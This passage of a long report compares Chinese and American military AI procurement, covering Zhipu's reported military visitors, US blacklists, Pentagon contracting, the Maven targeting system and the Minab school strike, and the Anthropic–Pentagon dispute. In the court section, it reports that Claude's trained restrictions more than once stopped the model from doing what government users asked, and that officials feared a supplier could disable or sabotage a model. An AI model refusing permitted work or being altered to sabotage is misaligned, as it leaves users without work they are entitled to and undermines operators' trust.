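The committees also reported that people associated with the Cyberspace Force's 1st Bureau had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. They understood the bureau's work to include signals intelligence and cyber espionage. They did not say what the visitors discussed, but had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. American intelligence agencies use that phrase when information is credible but not corroborated enough for a higher rating, though the committees may not have applied the same standard.

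If the account is right, the visits are more significant than the notice for GLM. The bureau could download GLM's published weights without meeting anyone, so repeated visits would make more sense if it wanted something else, such as technical help or an unreleased model. Zhipu would be a natural choice for a cyber unit because, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, the American standards agency NIST judged Zhipu's latest model the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber work.

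But officials' visits alone don't establish that a company has a contract, because officials could also visit to inspect its security or recruit its staff. The public annex about Zhipu is no more than a page long. The report also has a classified annex, so outsiders can't tell how much of the evidence is secret. The chairmen want Washington to restrict Chinese models more tightly, which gives them a reason to stress military links.

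When the Commerce Department moved to blacklist Zhipu in January 2025, the company said the decision lacked a factual basis, Cash reported for Reuters in *Chinese AI-related firm Zhipu says strongly opposes inclusion in US export control*. Zhipu's statement came long before the House report and doesn't address the visits.

The American companies in the inquiry were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb told investigators it ran customised Qwen models on computers in the United States. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had never paid a Chinese model developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. None of the three companies immediately responded to Smalley's request for comment on the report (*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026).

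### Selling to the PLA and publishing a model

If Airbnb can run Qwen without any agreement with Alibaba, so can a PLA unit. Alibaba wouldn't necessarily be paid or even know. Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by March 2026, according to Luong, and no developer could track who uses them all.

A PLA contract for a DeepSeek tool doesn't by itself make DeepSeek a military supplier. Typically, the PLA pays another company, such as 100 Trust, to provide the servers, install the published model and connect it to a unit's files. DeepSeek becomes a supplier if it sells the PLA a service, sends engineers or trains a special version. An award notice in DeepSeek's name, a payment to it or a record of its technical support would be much stronger evidence of that than a PLA request that mentions its model.

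Chinese military researchers have used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train their own defence systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents. This use is likewise not evidence that an American company such as OpenAI has a contract with the PLA.

An American commander would face the same published model whether the PLA downloaded it or got it from a supplier, but a supplier can also fix faults and provide improvements before competitors see them. The difference also matters for policy, because Washington can put pressure on a supplier's business but can't recall weights that the PLA has already downloaded.

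### Why most suppliers are on neither American blacklist

The United States has two main lists of Chinese companies with alleged military ties, with different effects. One is the Commerce Department's Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send a listed organisation American goods, software or technology covered by the rules, and the department usually refuses. An interagency committee can add an organisation if it has specific evidence of a threat to American security or foreign policy. The list doesn't stop Americans from buying from these organisations or downloading their models, such as Zhipu's GLM.

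The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies mainly restricts what the Pentagon may buy. It covers companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States and either belong to the PLA's network or contribute to military-civil fusion. From June 2026, American law bars the Pentagon from contracting directly with listed companies, and a year later from buying their products through other firms. Being listed also hurts a company's reputation with investors, but doesn't by itself ban exports to it. In late 2025, Republican lawmakers urged the Pentagon to add DeepSeek, the robot maker Unitree and 15 other companies to the list, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026).

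In a separate measure, the Department of Homeland Security ordered a ban on DeepSeek in federal civilian agencies' computer systems in October 2026, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The ban protects American networks but does not stop the PLA from using the model.

The Entity List includes some of the largest suppliers in the Georgetown data, such as CETC's 54th and 28th institutes and the Seven Sons. iFlytek has been on it since 2019. But McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the non-traditional vendors and research institutions faced no American sanctions. Because the listed organisations tend to be large, the lists probably cover a much larger share of the money than of the suppliers.

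Small companies are easy to miss because officials have to identify each one and gather evidence against it, and a firm with two modest contracts rarely attracts attention. Many sell only within China, which keeps them outside the Pentagon list's scope. According to QOSHE, the owner of a small company can also close it and register a new one with the same staff. A rule that covers subsidiaries of listed companies would still miss a business owned by a listed company's executives, as iFlytek Digital was after 2021.

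Listing more of these suppliers could badly hurt companies that depend on Nvidia chips or American design software, but it would probably do little harm to 100 Trust, which advertises Chinese components and builds on Huawei processors. Sun argues that chip controls have made such companies more dependent on the Chinese state and more eager to prove their loyalty through military work. This may be partly right, though Beijing was pushing for domestic technology anyway.

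Restrictions on universities would harm both countries. McFaul and colleagues warn that blanket restrictions could end useful research and weaken American science, and they favour decisions based on evidence about each institution. The award notices are some of the best evidence for such decisions, but Beijing could easily withdraw them, as it has already withdrawn foreign access to some company registers and court records.

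## How the US armed forces buy AI

The US armed forces buy AI on a much larger scale than anything in China's public contract notices, and they have used it in a major war. But many of the largest American dollar figures are contract ceilings or budget requests, and Congress may never provide much of the money.

### Who sells AI to the Pentagon

Established contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and RTX build the aircraft, missiles and radars that much military AI has to run on. An outside company that writes AI for a fighter usually needs the manufacturer's help to connect it to the aircraft's sensors. The established contractors also receive large sums through flexible agreements partly meant to attract newcomers. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that Lockheed Martin received $3.1 billion through such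 agreements from 2021 to 2024 and Northrop Grumman received $2.7 billion.

Palantir, Anduril and other firms that grew on venture capital usually develop a product with investors' money and then try to sell it, while established contractors more often wait for the Pentagon to pay for development. In 2025 the Army signed an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years, according to *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026). In March 2026 the Army signed a ten-year agreement with Anduril worth up to $20 billion.

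The commercial AI and cloud companies earn most of their money from civilians. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract with a ceiling of $9 billion. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. It later fell out with Anthropic over limits on how the military could use its models. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply AI for classified networks, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

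A contract's ceiling is the most the government may order under it. The ceiling on Palantir's Army agreement averages $1 billion a year, but the Army could order far less.

### The AI budget and the bill it depends on

The Pentagon asked Congress for $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, according to MeriTalk, a government-technology news site. Of this, $46 billion would pay for AI infrastructure, much of it government-owned. The infrastructure would include data centres, computing hubs near the main overseas commands and containers of servers that units can take into the field. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) says the military has until now bought its processors in disconnected clusters.

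If half of the $46 billion were spent on Nvidia's B300 chips at about $40,000 each, it would buy roughly 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than one and a half times Huawei's output for 2026.

The Pentagon also asked for $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them. But it put this and the $46 billion in a $350 billion package that depends on a reconciliation bill, a special budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. In November Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a bill of that size was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). He thought a smaller one might still pass, to pay for operations in Venezuela and Iran.

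Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the package into their regular spending bill, which is not yet law. They were also unhappy that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

### Routes to a contract

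If an Army division wants software that finds camouflaged vehicles in drone video, the Army ordinarily writes a requirement, requests the money in its budget and waits for Congress to approve it. It then runs a competition under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's standard purchasing rules, and tests the product before buying it in quantity.

If the division had made its case in March 2026, the 2027 request would already have been nearly finished, and the next budget would provide money in October 2027 at the earliest, 19 months later. Congress often misses its October deadline and passes a continuing resolution, which keeps existing programmes going but generally prevents new ones from starting. In fiscal year 2025, the military operated under a continuing resolution for the entire year for the first time.

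An "other transaction agreement" avoids much of this delay if the Army already has research money available. The standard purchasing rules don't apply, so the Army and the company can negotiate all the terms, including who owns the software. A large contractor can qualify if at least one non-traditional firm takes part or if industry shares the cost, which is how Lockheed Martin gets so much of this money. The Army can order production without another competition if it chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeds. The Pentagon committed $1.8 billion through these agreements in 2016 and more than $18 billion in 2024.

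The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, uses the same kind of agreement. It publishes a short description of a military problem, and companies reply with a brief pitch. It invites the companies with the best pitches to demonstrate their products and aims to sign a prototype agreement within 60 to 90 days. The Pentagon asked for $956 million for the unit in 2027, much less than it requested for AI infrastructure.

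The Pentagon's ordinary contracting rules probably put companies off, but less than one might expect. Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, and they generally saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite the rules.

### The gap between a prototype and a programme

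A company can build a prototype that soldiers like and still never get a large order. The office that pays for the prototype often doesn't control the production budget, and the office that does may have committed its money years earlier. Start-ups call this gap the "valley of death", because a small company can run out of cash while it waits.

Nobody knows what share of the Pentagon's prototypes reach production, because the Pentagon doesn't track which ordinary contracts began as prototypes. In 2024 it used other transaction agreements to commit more than $16 billion to prototypes and only $2 billion to production. This gap doesn't measure the failure rate, because prototypes can move to ordinary contracts for production. Plans for 10 of 18 weapon systems that GAO examined included this switch, partly because ordinary contracts give officials a better view of the contractor's costs.

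The armed forces can cut back a programme even after signing a production agreement. The Army gave Microsoft an agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets meant to help soldiers see and find targets. The headsets had hardware and software problems, and the Army cut the programme back and planned a new competition.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Few people in Washington defend the old system, and the Trump administration and Congress have changed a lot of it quickly:

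- In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made other transaction agreements the default for programmes using the Pentagon's software route.
- In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to prefer such agreements more generally and to remove unnecessary rules.
- In November 2025 Hegseth ordered a reorganisation of weapons buying and of the process by which the services agree on requirements.
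- In December 2025 Congress passed reforms to reduce delays and make commercial purchases easier.
- In January 2026 Hegseth announced an "AI-first" strategy, which includes a set of projects meant to show how fast the department can adopt AI.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found little improvement by July. Major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, slightly longer than the year before. This is weak evidence against the reforms, because most of those programmes began long before them and many are ships or aircraft.

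The Pentagon's existing fast track is supposed to take no more than five years, but GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology. GAO also found that most programmes had workforce problems and were not replacing staff who left. The reforms give contracting officers more freedom to negotiate, which requires experience, so losing experienced staff could cancel out some of the benefit.

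### Maven, from drone video to the war on Iran

Project Maven is the clearest case of a prototype that became a major programme. The Pentagon founded it in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor.

The Maven Smart System, the software platform that grew out of the project, now does much more than label video. A commander's staff in the Middle East could use it to combine 179 sources of data in 2024. According to CSIS, a strike can go through these steps on one screen:

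1. Software marks a possible target in satellite or drone imagery with a yellow box.
2. An analyst checks the label.
3. The system ranks the aircraft or weapons that could attack it, using factors such as distance, time and fuel.
4. A person picks one and orders the strike.
5. Sensors show what happened.

The staff previously had to copy information by hand between eight or nine systems. Large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, have since let analysts query the data in ordinary English and ask for possible courses of action.

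In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from an Army corps used Maven to match the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. However, an exercise is easier than a war, and much of the other public information about Maven comes from Palantir or its customers.

In May 2024 Palantir received a five-year Maven contract worth up to $480 million. DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025) reported that the Pentagon raised the ceiling by $795 million a year later because it expected more demand. CSIS estimates that the number of Maven users grew from 20,000 to roughly 80,000 over the following year, assuming growth continued at the rate Palantir claims.

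In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven system become a "program of record", with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. Every regional command was already using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Maven took nine years to become a program of record, although its image-analysis part did so at the military's mapping agency in 2023.

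The United States was at war by the time of Feinberg's order. It and Israel had attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven existed, which seems overstated. On the first day of heavy bombing in Iraq in 2003, the United States and its allies flew about 1,700 sorties and launched about 500 cruise missiles. The number of targets a force can hit also depends on its aircraft and missiles, and planners could prepare a first-day list months ahead. Maven may have helped mainly by letting fewer people do the work and by finding new targets as the war went on.

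After a month the total had reached 13,000, or about 400 a day after the first day. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that by July the American commander had told Washington the target list was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven seems to have done what its users wanted, but hitting more targets didn't end the war.

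### What is known about the Minab school strike

On the first morning, two Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

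Several news organisations have quoted American officials confirming that the United States was involved in the strike on the Iranian school. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late November, so most of what is known about AI's part comes from Bloomberg. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. It also quoted officials involved in the inquiry who blamed outdated imagery, flawed intelligence, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). Erfan's headline mentions only AI, which was one of several causes the officials named. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

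The public record doesn't show whether Maven found the site in new imagery or took it from an old list, whether a language model played any part, or how long anyone spent checking. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision, and he is probably right. But human approval adds little protection if the system presents an old military site as a current one and the reviewer has a minute to look at it.

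Bad data can cause the same disaster without AI. In 1999 American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners used outdated maps. AI adds to the danger because a staff can process hundreds of targets before anyone notices that the data are old. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent such errors, and so don't get them.

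*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after Maven was introduced, but the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes there in 2017, so the software may not have caused the increase.

### Replicator and the drone programmes that followed

The Pentagon has had less success with drones than with software. In August 2023 it announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones within two years, mainly to counter China. By the deadline, hundreds had been delivered, according to press reports. Replicator had no permanent office or steady funding, and in late 2025 the Pentagon folded it into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), according to Defense One (2026).

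The new group received $225.9 million for 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) pointed out that all but $1 billion of that depended on the reconciliation bill. According to the Department of War's breakdown, $16.9 billion of the $53.6 billion in that bill, less than a third, would go to buying unmanned systems and giving industry a reason to expand. Another $14.4 billion is for defence against drones, and $13.5 billion is for logistics.

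In October Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion to mass-produce drones (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). The Senate bill offers $3 billion in additional regular funding (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Defense, 2027*). That would be 13 times the group's 2026 budget, but any manufacturer that expanded because of the original request would get much less business than it expected.

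The Pentagon's separate Drone Dominance Program plans to buy hundreds of thousands of small attack drones by 2027 for about $1 billion. American forces have already used the LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that costs only about $35,000 and resembles Iran's Shahed, in the war on Iran.

### The two buying systems compared

Spending totals are the least useful comparison. Maven's contract ceiling of $1.275 billion is more than twice the known value of all the Georgetown contracts, but it covers five years and the Georgetown data cover two. More importantly, American totals include major programmes of a kind that China keeps secret. The Pentagon even published the $2.4 billion total for an "AI-enabled deterrence" programme whose details are classified. American figures aren't fully reliable either, since the Pentagon failed its ninth audit in November.

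The United States has a clear lead in private capital. Anduril raised $2.5 billion in a single funding round in 2025, and no known Chinese military start-up has raised nearly as much. China relies more on state funds and local governments, and the totals they announce may never have been invested. But private investors need the prospect of orders, and the Senate committee warned that one-off funding discourages companies from investing in research and factories.

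It is harder to say which country has more competition. Hundreds of small Chinese companies win modest contracts, while a few American newcomers have won very large ones. But Palantir received the Maven contract without competition, and it will be hard to displace now that every command uses its software. Figures on "non-traditional" suppliers aren't useful for this comparison, because the American category includes Microsoft and the drug company AstraZeneca.

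China and the United States may be about equally fast at small AI projects. The Georgetown researchers think China is faster at prototyping. They found short development deadlines in many PLA documents and contrasted them with an American system that has long "moved at a glacial pace", according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site. This contrast is partly unfair because it sets small Chinese experiments against American acquisition as a whole. The Defense Innovation Unit's 60 to 90 days is a closer comparison, and the PLA deadlines are only what buyers asked for.

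China probably has the advantage in mass-producing drones, given its factories and the record of the US Replicator program, but there is no public count of Chinese deliveries to check this against. American forces can expand their use of software quickly once they decide to, as they did with Maven after 2024.

The American lead is largest in combat use. American staffs have used AI to plan thousands of real strikes, and they have learned about stale data and rushed reviews in a way no exercise could teach. The PLA has no comparable experience. But Iran couldn't attack American satellites and data networks as China would, so the war with Iran is a poor test of whether Maven would keep working against the PLA.

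## What each government can demand of its technology companies

Some of the companies whose AI the two militaries want could do without military customers. American officials are roughly right when they say, as they often do, that a Chinese company must obey its government. The party could compel it if it insisted, though it may not often need to. Their claim that an American company can refuse has been harder to defend since 2026, when the US government blacklisted a leading American AI company after a dispute over contract terms and, in a separate action, caused it to withdraw two models.

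### What Chinese law requires

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law" and to keep secret what they learn about those efforts. Article 14 lets intelligence bodies, including the PLA's intelligence units, request "necessary" help. Anyone who obstructs their work risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases.

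Lawyers disagree about how much this adds. A Chinese law firm working for Huawei argued in 2018 that the law didn't oblige the company to put back doors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording hardly matters, because no Chinese court would stop the party from getting what it wanted. Clarke's argument seems stronger for demands the leadership really cares about. However, the law covers only intelligence work. An agency could use it to get a company's user data, or perhaps an unreleased model, but it is poorly suited to making a company spend three years developing targeting software.

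The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 goes further, but only after the national legislature's standing committee decides on a general or partial mobilisation, which it has never done under this law. Every organisation then "has the obligation to accept" the requisition of civilian resources, with compensation for direct losses. The law defines these resources as facilities, equipment, sites and other materials, so the PLA could clearly take over a data centre. It is less clear that model weights would count. The government could also require most adults of working age, presumably including AI engineers, to do support work for the armed forces.

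The Data Security Law of 2021 applies in peacetime. When the police or state security bodies need data for national security or a criminal investigation, "relevant organizations and individuals shall cooperate". This provision doesn't mention the PLA. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), which is negligible for a company the size of Alibaba. If large companies comply, it is probably because they fear what else officials could do to them more than they fear the fine.

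### The party's informal levers

A company in China with three or more Communist Party members is supposed to have a party organisation. In state-owned companies, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In private companies, the committee has a weaker formal role, mostly organising members and passing on policy. Outsiders can't easily tell how much influence a committee has, so its existence is weak evidence that the party directs a company's research.

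The state also buys small shareholdings that carry special rights. In 2021 state investors, including a fund backed by the internet regulator, bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. State investors took similar stakes in units of Weibo and Alibaba. The state seems to use these stakes mainly to control what the platforms publish, but a state-appointed director could also object if managers turned down military work.

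Subsidies also give officials influence, but often at the provincial level rather than in Beijing. Lin (2026) reports in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that more than thirty provincial governments are backing rival AI companies, and one province's AI plan cites competition with other regions as the reason for its investments. Lin accepts that Beijing has the legal means to compel companies but argues that the aims of state and market often conflict. A company that depends on provincial money has to please a governor who wants jobs and a famous local champion, and who may not care much about the PLA.

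Chinese officials can also punish a company by withholding licences, though this is a less precise tool. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public generally needs a security assessment and has to register its algorithm with the internet regulator. From July 2021, regulators licensed no new video games for about eight months, which hurt Tencent, the country's largest games company.

The games freeze was part of a wider campaign against large technology companies. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's finance affiliate, which was about to raise more than $34 billion. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market position. That July they ordered the ride-hailing company Didi off app stores, days after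 it listed in New York. The regulators had real complaints about risky lending, monopoly and data security, and none of these cases was about military work. Still, an executive who had watched them would hesitate to refuse a request from party leaders.

### What a Chinese AI company could refuse

A Chinese company that doesn't want PLA work can fairly easily avoid it quietly, by declining to bid, asking too high a price or never applying for the licences. There is no well-documented case of a Chinese AI company openly refusing a PLA request, but some may have refused, since neither side would want to publicise it.

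The known cases of reluctance come from other fields:

- In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and Tencent were refusing to give customers' loan data to a credit-scoring company backed by the central bank.
- Didi listed in New York although regulators had urged it to wait. They later fined it 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion).
- Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore in 2025. When Meta agreed to buy it, China's commerce ministry opened a review.

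These companies resisted when obeying would have cost them a lot of money, and the state sometimes kept pursuing the matter. It is hard to say whether they would take the same risk over a military request, which officials could present as a test of loyalty.

The PLA can probably buy most of what it needs without forcing any company to sell. China has about 5,100 AI companies, by the count Lin cites, and price wars have wiped out profits at many of them, so a buyer refused by one company can usually find another. Compulsion would matter most if the PLA wanted something only one company had, such as an unreleased model or the technical help that Zhipu's reported military visitors may have been seeking.

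### American powers of compulsion

The US government has compulsory powers as well. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require any company capable of the work to accept contracts "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" and put them ahead of its other orders. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

The act works best for goods that a company already sells. Officials could probably make a cloud company serve the Army before its other customers. It is much less clear that they could make an AI company drop a restriction from its terms or retrain a model. Under Commerce Department rules, a company can normally reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept the company's regular terms of sale or orders an item the company doesn't supply. An AI company could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, and that a model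 without its safety training is a product it doesn't make.

The US government can also compel internet and phone companies to help with surveillance, often in secret. Yahoo fought one such demand before a secret court and lost in 2008, and most of the record stayed classified until 2014. But when Apple refused in 2016 to write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, the FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case.

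In ordinary purchasing, the Pentagon relies on contract terms. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 requires every Pentagon contract for AI services to include an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the military use the product for anything the law allows. In principle, a company that dislikes the clause can turn down the contract, though Anthropic's experience suggests that doing so can be expensive.

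### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms for Pentagon use always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The latter would include a system in which Claude identifies a target, decides that the conditions for attack are met and launches the weapon. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the exclusions were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the exclusions. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while these terms were in force.

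In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing surveillance law wasn't written with AI in mind. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception, an arrangement that commanders would have good reason to dislike.

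On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second implies that it is essential. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th.

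At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even activity unrelated to defence. He also said the Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months. When the war on Iran began the next day, Maven reportedly still included Claude.

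The formal designation is dated 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The two sides did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
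| Broadest act covered | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | District court, San Francisco | Court of appeals, Washington |
| Final ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions in March and ruled against most of them in August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had given the company no chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the law's definition of a risk. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the result. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but the company showed that it couldn't reach or change a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then argued instead that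 an update could be sabotaged, and conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The D.C. Circuit, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an ongoing operation. The majority thought the Pentagon was therefore reasonably unsure whether Claude would work when needed. On the First Amendment, it held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

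The different wording of the two laws explains part of the conflict. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read "manipulate" to mean operating or controlling something skilfully, so a company can be a risk without a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress meant the law for deliberate subversion by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology industry group, supported Anthropic in the case, but its account of the ruling's reach is consistent with the opinion.

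The disagreement about motive is harder to reconcile. Michael's memo cites both Anthropic's terms and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two opinions also describe the incidents differently. Judge Lin noted that one refusal happened at a public health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude in the disputed operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

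The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander needs to know in advance what software will do, and a supplier's restrictions make that less certain even without any sabotage. This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Judge Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker reason to stop other contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

For now, Anthropic has lost its Pentagon business but not its other government work. The surviving designation also stops contractors from using Claude on defence contracts, as MeriTalk explains. Judge Lin's ruling blocks Trump's ban at other agencies and Hegseth's wider boycott, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's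 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The June 2026 withdrawal order

On 12 June the Commerce Department used a different power, export control, to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Export law allows this because it treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. Anthropic responded by cutting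 off access for everyone, including Americans.

Officials cited national security. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) describes a concern that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models. The department ended the licence requirement on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). It wasn't clear what changes or assurances had satisfied officials, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

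There is no public evidence that the June order was punishment for the Pentagon dispute, and other parts of the government were working with Anthropic on Mythos at the time of the lawsuits. But the order shows that officials can use export controls to take models off the American market, in this case for 18 days, even when no law prohibits selling them to Americans.

### Refusing, setting conditions, suing and speaking out

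People often say that China commands its technology companies while the United States relies on the market. The two countries differ most in their courts and least in the conditions a company can set.

A company in either country can usually avoid military work by never seeking it. Google left Project Maven in 2018 and still does business with the Pentagon. Anthropic was already a supplier when it got into trouble during a public argument with the Pentagon, even though Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another product. An American company that has never sold to the military is probably still safe. A Chinese company is probably safe too until a senior leader wants its help, and then it has little legal protection.

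It has become much harder for American companies to set conditions on military use. Before 2026 the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's two exclusions for about two years. Its standard clause now rules out such exclusions, and under the September ruling a company that insists on them can also be barred from other contractors' defence work. In China, DeepSeek's licence for its V3 model, released in December 2024, forbade military use "in any way". There is no public sign that DeepSeek tried to enforce this against the PLA, and it released later models under a licence without the ban. The two countries are now fairly close on whether companies can set such conditions, although an American company can still negotiate and publish its terms.

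Anthropic sued ten days after Hegseth's announcement and won an injunction in less than a month. Jack Ma disappeared from public view for nearly three months after regulators stopped Ant's stock market listing, and Ant didn't take them to court. Chinese companies can sue their government's agencies over many things, but not over acts of state in national defence, and the courts answer to the Communist Party. Chinese companies have had more success suing the Pentagon. Xiaomi, a phone maker, won an injunction in an American court in 2021 against its listing as a Chinese military company, and the Pentagon then removed it from the list.

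However, American courts can be slow and deferential. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the second designation, partly because the country was at war. Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if they took full effect. A smaller company might go out of business before winning such a case.

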